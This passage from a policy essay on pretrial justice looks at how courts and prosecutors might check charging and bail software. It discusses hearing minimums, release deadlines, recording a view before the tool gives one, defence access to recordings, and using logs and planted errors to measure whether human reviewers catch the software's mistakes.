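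The most direct remedy is a minimum length for each hearing, but a badly designed minimum would keep people in jail. If Daniel's court had to spend ten minutes on each of its 60 cases, the judge would need ten hours and has only three. Eighteen people would get a careful hearing and the other 42 would go back to their cells, with another 60 cases due the next morning. A cap of 18 cases a session would have the same effect.

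The minimum should therefore apply only before a judge detains someone. If 45 of the 60 cases are easy releases that take two minutes each, the judge has 90 minutes left for the other 15, enough to hear nine of them at ten minutes each. The court still needs a second judge for the remaining six, or a rule about what happens when nobody can hear them.

One such rule would be to release anyone whose review the court doesn't complete by a deadline. The burden of a shortage of judges would then fall on the state, which could hire more judges or charge fewer people. The harm from waiting in detention is large. Smith cites a study of Harris County by Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, who found that detention made people accused of misdemeanours 25 percent more likely to plead guilty. They estimated that about 17 percent of detained people who pleaded guilty wouldn't have been convicted if they had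 been released.

The rule might free a dangerous person because a judge was ill. Allowing one short extension in cases of serious violence would reduce that risk. Officials can also meet a deadline without doing the work, as Harris County did with its paper hearings, so the rule would have to define a completed review. At a minimum, the accused should be present, the defence lawyer should have had the report and the recording, and the judge should have considered release.

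No court described here has tried this combination. The closest evidence is from Illinois, where detention hearings became longer after the state limited who could be detained, though the law didn't set a minimum length.

### Recording a view before the software gives one

The software could withhold its recommendation until the prosecutor has read the police report and entered a provisional decision with a one-line reason, so that the software can't sway that decision. The office would also learn how often the recommendation changes her mind, and in which direction. California's race-blind charging already follows a similar order, with prosecutors recording a first decision before they see the full file.

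A 1,500-word report takes six minutes to read, but the prosecutor in the earlier example had three minutes for each of her 80 files, so she might type "charge" just to unlock the screen. An office could instead lock the software for only a random fifth of the files. Reading those 16 reports would take 96 minutes of her four-hour shift and leave two minutes and 15 seconds for each of the other files. That is a real drawback, but the office would have a genuine sample of what she thinks without the software's help.

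The evidence for this measure is indirect. In Dane County, seeing a recommendation for cash bail made the judge more likely to impose it, so the order in which people see things probably matters. But someone who has committed to an answer may stick to it even when the software is right. An office should test the measure before requiring it of everyone.

Written reasons are meant to slow an official down in a similar way. Smith would require them whenever a court does anything other than release a person on a promise to return. The judge would have to explain, with the ruling or shortly afterwards, how the factors listed in the law apply to the facts of the case. Smith expects this to make judges engage with the law and to give the public and higher courts something to check. It would also make detention more work than release. An office that requires prosecutors to explain themselves only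 when they disagree with the software creates the opposite incentive, because agreeing takes less work.

Courts have called such requirements impractical. In *ODonnell*, the appeals court rejected an order for written explanations, and in *Schultz v. Alabama* (2022) another federal appeals court refused to require even spoken explanations that address the factors in the law. Smith quotes an estimate that Americans faced more than 13 million new misdemeanour cases in 2015. If Daniel's judge detained 15 people and spent five minutes writing about each, the writing would take 75 minutes of a three-hour session.

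Smith replies that a system that lacks the resources to give reasons is prosecuting more people than it can treat fairly. This is persuasive as criticism, but it doesn't establish how a county would respond. The county might charge fewer people, or it might buy software that writes the reasons.

Smith worries about boilerplate and suggests demanding details specific to the case and quick review by another court. Language models make the demand for details less useful. A model can mention the tie, the missed court date and the job interview within seconds, so a detailed order no longer shows that the judge thought about Daniel. A better safeguard would be for the judge to state the main reason aloud before seeing any draft and to answer the defence's best point. That would take perhaps twenty seconds, and the court's recording would show that it happened.

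### Getting back to the recording

Links from an AI summary to its sources can't show what the summary leaves out. Charging software should therefore also have to answer a few fixed questions for every case: what the accused said about the alleged offence, whether the video contradicts the report, and what evidence nobody has collected yet. For each question, it would show a clip or report that nothing was found.

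In Daniel's case, the first question would lead to the 40 seconds about the phone call. Listening to the clip would also reveal if the transcript had turned "didn't" into "did". Watching a clip that long for all 60 people would take a judge 40 minutes of the session, so the lawyers should watch first and play only the clips that matter. The software might still wrongly report that it found nothing. No study described here has measured whether this kind of access changes charges, but it gives the reviewer something to check besides the summary.

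An independent tool for the defence is valuable because it directly addresses the shared errors. It should come from a different supplier than the prosecution's where possible, and the defender's office should control it. Even with identical software, the two sides would be less likely to miss the same facts because they look for different things. A prosecutor might search Daniel's recording for "took" or "jacket", while his lawyer would try "forgot" and "pay".

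Money is the obvious obstacle, as Kentucky's public defenders found with JusticeText. A legislature could require any county that buys charging software to pay for a defence tool as well. The tool would be wasted if the police sent the recording a month later or the county sent no lawyer to the hearing, so the law would have to address both problems.

### Finding out whether reviewers catch anything

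A log could record what the software recommended, whether the prosecutor opened the recording, how long she spent and what she decided. Software can collect this cheaply. The share of recommendations that people reject is not an adequate summary of the log, because a high share doesn't by itself prove independence.

How often an office changes the software's recommendations does not by itself show whether its review works. Suppose two offices each receive 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. The first office changes 20 of them, fixing nine wrong ones but spoiling 11 that were right, which leaves 12 wrong charges. The second changes only eight, all of them wrong, which leaves two. The first office looks more independent but does worse than the software would have done alone. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because reviewers should seldom reject recommendations if most of them are good.

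Logs are more useful for deciding where to look. If a prosecutor approved 200 charges in eight seconds each and never opened a recording, a supervisor can tell that something is wrong without knowing the override rate. For less obvious cases, experienced lawyers could review a random sample without knowing what the software or the prosecutor had decided.

Planted errors measure how many mistakes people catch, which is what matters, but the estimate is unreliable without enough cases. A prosecutor who catches 10 of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent, so an office should pool the results rather than rank individuals. Pooling would also ease the worry about surveillance that Mitchell and colleagues raise.

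The county should test prosecutors and judges on the same errors, planted in copies of closed cases so that nobody's liberty is at stake. Suppose each group misses 50 out of 100 errors. If their mistakes were independent, about 25 errors would get past both. If 45 get past both, judges are catching only five of the 50 that prosecutors missed, and the second review adds little. India's draft provides for controlled testing of AI systems before courts adopt them, but the testing covers the software's accuracy and reliability, not whether judges notice its mistakes.

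The county could use the same tests to decide how long review should take. If prosecutors catch 30 percent of planted errors in three minutes and 60 percent in six, the county knows that three more minutes doubles the share they catch, and it can set caseloads accordingly. If the extra time makes no difference, the county would do more good by spending the money on defenders or on getting recordings to them sooner.

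Defence lawyers should receive the pooled results and the log for their own client's case, and they need a way to act on them. If the log shows that nobody opened the recording before a judge detained Daniel, his lawyer should be entitled to a new hearing the same day, and to his release if the court can't hold one.
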